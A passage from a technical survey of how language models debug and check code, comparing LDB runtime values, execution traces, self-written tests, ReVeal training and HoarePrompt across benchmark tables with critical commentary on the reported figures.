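| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 73.8 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 82.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B, HumanEval | 49.4 | 53.0 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| CodeLlama 34B, TransCoder | 69.8 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B, MBPP | 51.2 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| StarCoder 15B, HumanEval | 39.0 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 39.6 |
| StarCoder 15B, TransCoder | 61.8 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
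| StarCoder 15B, MBPP | 51.6 | 54.4 | 54.8 | 55.4 |

LDB has the best score in every row, but usually not by much. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, it gained 9.1 points, compared with 7.3 for line-by-line explanation, a difference of three problems out of 164. StarCoder gained only one problem on HumanEval, so accurate runtime values don't help much when the model can't use them to fix its code.

Every method in the table starts with a program known to fail a test, so false alarms can do little damage. The results therefore don't show whether a judge given runtime values can tell a correct program from an incorrect one.

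Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether LDB had correctly identified the faulty block. GPT-4 agreed with LDB in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, but the check covered only successful repairs, where LDB was most likely to be right.

One of their exemplars also labels the same error inconsistently. Its function should add up the odd numbers in even positions, but the condition selects even numbers. This condition appears in the first block and in those that follow, yet the exemplar marks the first block correct, because it sets the total to 0, and the later ones incorrect.

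### Lines, blocks or functions

Zhong and colleagues also ran LDB with single lines and with whole functions as the unit to judge. These are the HumanEval results, with the average number of debugging rounds:

| Unit | GPT-3.5 (%) | Rounds | CodeLlama 34B (%) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 80.5 | 6.4 | 53.7 | 9.1 |
| Block | 82.9 | 6.2 | 55.5 | 7.8 |
| Function | 79.9 | 8.1 | 53.7 | 9.3 |

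The LDB paper suggests that lines did worse than blocks because a single line carries too little meaning for the model to judge. That may be true, but the evidence is weak. Blocks beat lines by only four problems with GPT-3.5 and three with CodeLlama. Line-by-line explanation without runtime values scored 81.1 per cent with GPT-3.5, slightly more than LDB with lines and values. If single lines carried too little meaning, that method should have scored lower too.

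The length of the record is another possible cause. The line version showed the model up to 50 lines with their values, while the block version showed up to 10 blocks. With CodeLlama, the line version used 72,000 tokens per problem and the block version used 52,000. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, similarly found that values from one failed test led to more repairs than values from all the failed tests.

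For word problems, there is little reason to label basic blocks instead of lines. The program for Grace and Alex, for example, has no loops or branches, so all five lines form one basic block. A judge that labels blocks could mark the whole program as wrong but couldn't identify the faulty line.

### Values compared with a fresh start

A repair loop that uses runtime values should also do better than writing new programs. Adnan and Kuhn tested this on tasks that an ordinary repair loop had failed to solve in six attempts.

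They first work out how much each kind of feedback could reveal about the location of an error. If any of 32 lines is equally likely to be the faulty one, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass or fail result, y the value the program returns, and τ the *trace*, the full record of values during the run. The trace determines the returned value, which determines the result, so

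I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I is the information that each one carries about L. A pass or fail result carries at most 1 bit. The trace carries at least as much as the returned value, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that a model can use it.

In the experiment, four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters either wrote six fresh programs per task, or wrote one and had five chances to repair it with values shown as comments. The table pools the tasks the four models solved. BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks that involve calling a wide range of functions.

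| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Fresh programs | Values from one test | Values from all failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

(The paper's abstract puts the repairs on BigCodeBench at 26.7 per cent, but 299 out of 1,014 is 29.5.)

Values clearly helped on BigCodeBench, and more so with larger models. The 7B model solved 93 tasks with values and 84 without, while the 72B model solved 58 with values and 34 without. A strong model that starts again without feedback may write the same wrong program. Values also cut the share of attempts that returned identical code from 28 to 8 per cent.

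On LiveCodeBench, values didn't help, partly because many of its tests are hidden and the model never sees the input that fails. But values made almost no difference on the visible tests either. The models passed those on 28.5 per cent of tasks with values and 27.8 per cent without. Adnan and Kuhn think programs for contest problems more often use the wrong method, in which case the trace accurately records a wrong method. They didn't classify the errors, so this is only a plausible guess.

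### When the model writes its own tests

Outside benchmarks, there is often no trusted test to start from. The model can write its own tests, but then it has to work out the expected results, which may be wrong.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write ten tests for each problem and rewrite any program that failed one. On HumanEval, 90 per cent of GPT-4o's tests had the correct expected output. But one wrong test is enough to reject a correct program, and all ten tests were right for only 59 per cent of the problems.

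In one case, a function had to return the *largest* index at which a number is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but it also wrote a test that expected 1 instead of 4 for the list [5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. To match the test, GPT-4o changed the program to return the first such index, which made the program wrong.

Based on the published figures, about 38 per cent of GPT-4o's correct HumanEval programs failed at least one of its own tests, compared with 80 per cent of its wrong ones. If rewriting repairs wrong programs at the same rate as it breaks correct ones, the loop should lower the score when the starting accuracy is above about 68 per cent. GPT-4o started at 87.8 per cent on a version of HumanEval with extra tests, and the loop did lower its score.

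The next table gives the percentage of problems solved after two rounds. In the "values only" column, the model received the test inputs and the values after each block, but no expected results, and had to judge whether the program was right.

| Model and benchmark | First program | Own tests | Values only | Trusted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 89.0 | 79.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
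| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval | 73.8 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, HumanEval | 81.7 | 75.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 46.0 | 48.0 | 47.6 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LiveCodeBench | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B, LiveCodeBench | 30.2 | 27.8 | 30.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, LiveCodeBench | 35.8 | 32.0 | 36.4 | not tested |

On HumanEval, every model did better with trusted tests and worse with tests it wrote itself. Showing a model the details of a failed self-written test did more harm than telling it only that its program had failed. Claude's score fell to 86.6 per cent when it learned only that its program was wrong, and to 79.3 per cent when it also saw the test.

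GPT-4o's own tests did improve its results on LiveCodeBench, where more than half of its first programs were wrong, so a rejection was more often justified. But Llama 3 70B got even fewer programs right at first, and its score still fell. A weak model probably repairs too few hard programs to make up for the ones it breaks.

Zhong and colleagues had left open whether a model can correct its code from the values alone, without knowing if the result is right. These results suggest that it can, though the gains are small. The values-only version did not change GPT-4o's correct index function, and it raised seven of the eight scores in the table, but a gain of 0.6 points on HumanEval is only one problem. Using more tests doesn't solve this, because the share of GPT-4o's test sets with no errors fell from 59 to 48 per cent when each set had 20 tests instead of 10.

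### Training a model to test its own code

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing tests. The model writes a program, then writes tests with expected results. An interpreter runs the program on the tests, and the model uses the results to revise both the program and the tests.

The model earns separate rewards for its programs and its tests. A revised program earns a reward for passing more of the problem's real tests than the previous version. A set of tests earns

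reward = (tests that the reference solution passes) / (tests written)

The model gets no reward when its programs pass its own tests, so it can't increase its reward by writing trivial code that is easy to test. During training, the software also runs the reference solution on every test and shows the model which tests are wrong. When the trained model works on new problems, there is no reference solution, so the loop treats every test as correct.

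During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, a trained 32-billion-parameter model solved 36.9 per cent of the problems with its first program, 39.5 per cent by the third and 42.4 per cent by the nineteenth, although it was trained with only three attempts. The same base model, trained to give a single answer without tests, scored 36.5 per cent.

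Jin and colleagues report that revision fixed 10.6 per cent of the wrong programs and broke only 0.2 per cent of the correct ones. Starting from 36.9 per cent correct, those rates would give 43.5 per cent, so the reported figures don't quite match. The untrained models broke a larger share of the correct programs.

Two details make the result less striking. The prompt tells the model to copy any sample tests from the problem description, so some of its tests come with trustworthy results. In a comparison on a related base model, the separate rewards added only half a percentage point over a reward for the final program alone (38.0 against 37.5 per cent).

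Strong models now write tests without special training, but it isn't clear how much they gain from it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied six models from 2025 as they tried to fix 500 real software issues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84 per cent of the issues and solved 74.4 per cent, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4 per cent and solved 71.8 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write tests, it still solved 359 issues but used 20 per cent more output tokens.

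The models could still run the projects' existing tests and short checks of their own, so the study doesn't show that running code is useless. The test files contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one. For the issues it solved, Claude wrote an average of 20 statements that print and 5 that check. It mostly used the files to look at values, much as LDB does.

### Describing the state in words

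A model can also describe a program's state without running it. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from Hoare logic, a way of proving programs correct. A *Hoare triple* consists of a piece of code, a condition that holds before it runs, and a condition that holds afterwards. HoarePrompt writes both conditions in ordinary language. For the faulty line in the Grace and Alex program, the condition afterwards might be "`alex_total` is 2 pounds more than 4 times Grace's weight". A judge could then compare that sentence with the question.

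The model first describes the valid inputs, then works through the program piece by piece, using its description of the state after each piece as the starting point for the next. For a loop, it describes the state after each of the first three passes and uses these descriptions as examples for describing the whole loop. Finally, the software adds the main descriptions to the program as comments, and the model judges the program as a whole.

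One test program was meant to find the largest product of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. A wrongly indented line updated the best result once, after the loop, instead of on every pass. With the descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B detected the error in all of its tries, up from 50 per cent without them, and Qwen2.5-72B detected it in 85 per cent, up from 35 per cent.

Bouras and colleagues then tried the method on 645 solutions to contest problems from 2024, half of them wrong. They measured the judges with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect judgement:

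| Model | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-written tests | HoarePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.099 | 0.250 |

The average improvement over the plain question is 72 per cent, but from a very low base. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Averaged over the four models, the judge passed 71 per cent of correct programs, up from 37 per cent, but it also passed 50 per cent of wrong programs, up from 25 per cent. A developer who mainly wants to catch faulty code might therefore prefer the plain question.

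HoarePrompt used about 64 times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. Bouras and colleagues don't compare it with a vote over many ordinary judgements that uses the same number of tokens. A version that describes each loop all at once used about 6 times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning and kept a good part of the benefit.

Their pilot study also gives evidence on how finely to divide a program. Adding a description after every statement improved on step-by-step reasoning by 20 per cent, but keeping only the descriptions at important points, such as after loops and return statements, raised the improvement to 62 per cent. This fits the view that LDB's line-level version suffered from too much detail, although the details here were the model's own descriptions and could be wrong.

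### What running a program can't reveal

Running a program is most useful when the code does something other than what it appears to do. Seeing the actual number makes a judge less likely to assume that `alex_total` holds the right weight because of its name. A run can also reveal an error that has no line of its own, such as a missing check for an empty list, if someone tries an empty list. The values cover only the lines that the chosen input reaches, so they don't show an error in a branch that never runs.

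Running a program can fail to expose a misread requirement, however many times it is run. If the model takes "2 pounds less" to mean "2 pounds more", it will write a test that expects 627, and the faulty program will pass. The problem is worse when the model sees the code first. According to *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that write tests while looking at a faulty program tend to write tests that confirm the fault. Only about 3 per cent of their tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one.

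Even a test that exposes a real bug can support the wrong repair. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026) describes tests that fail on the original program and pass on the model's repair, but also fail on the developers' own fix. The repair loop counts this as a success. Catching the mistake requires an expected result from someone who has read the requirement correctly.
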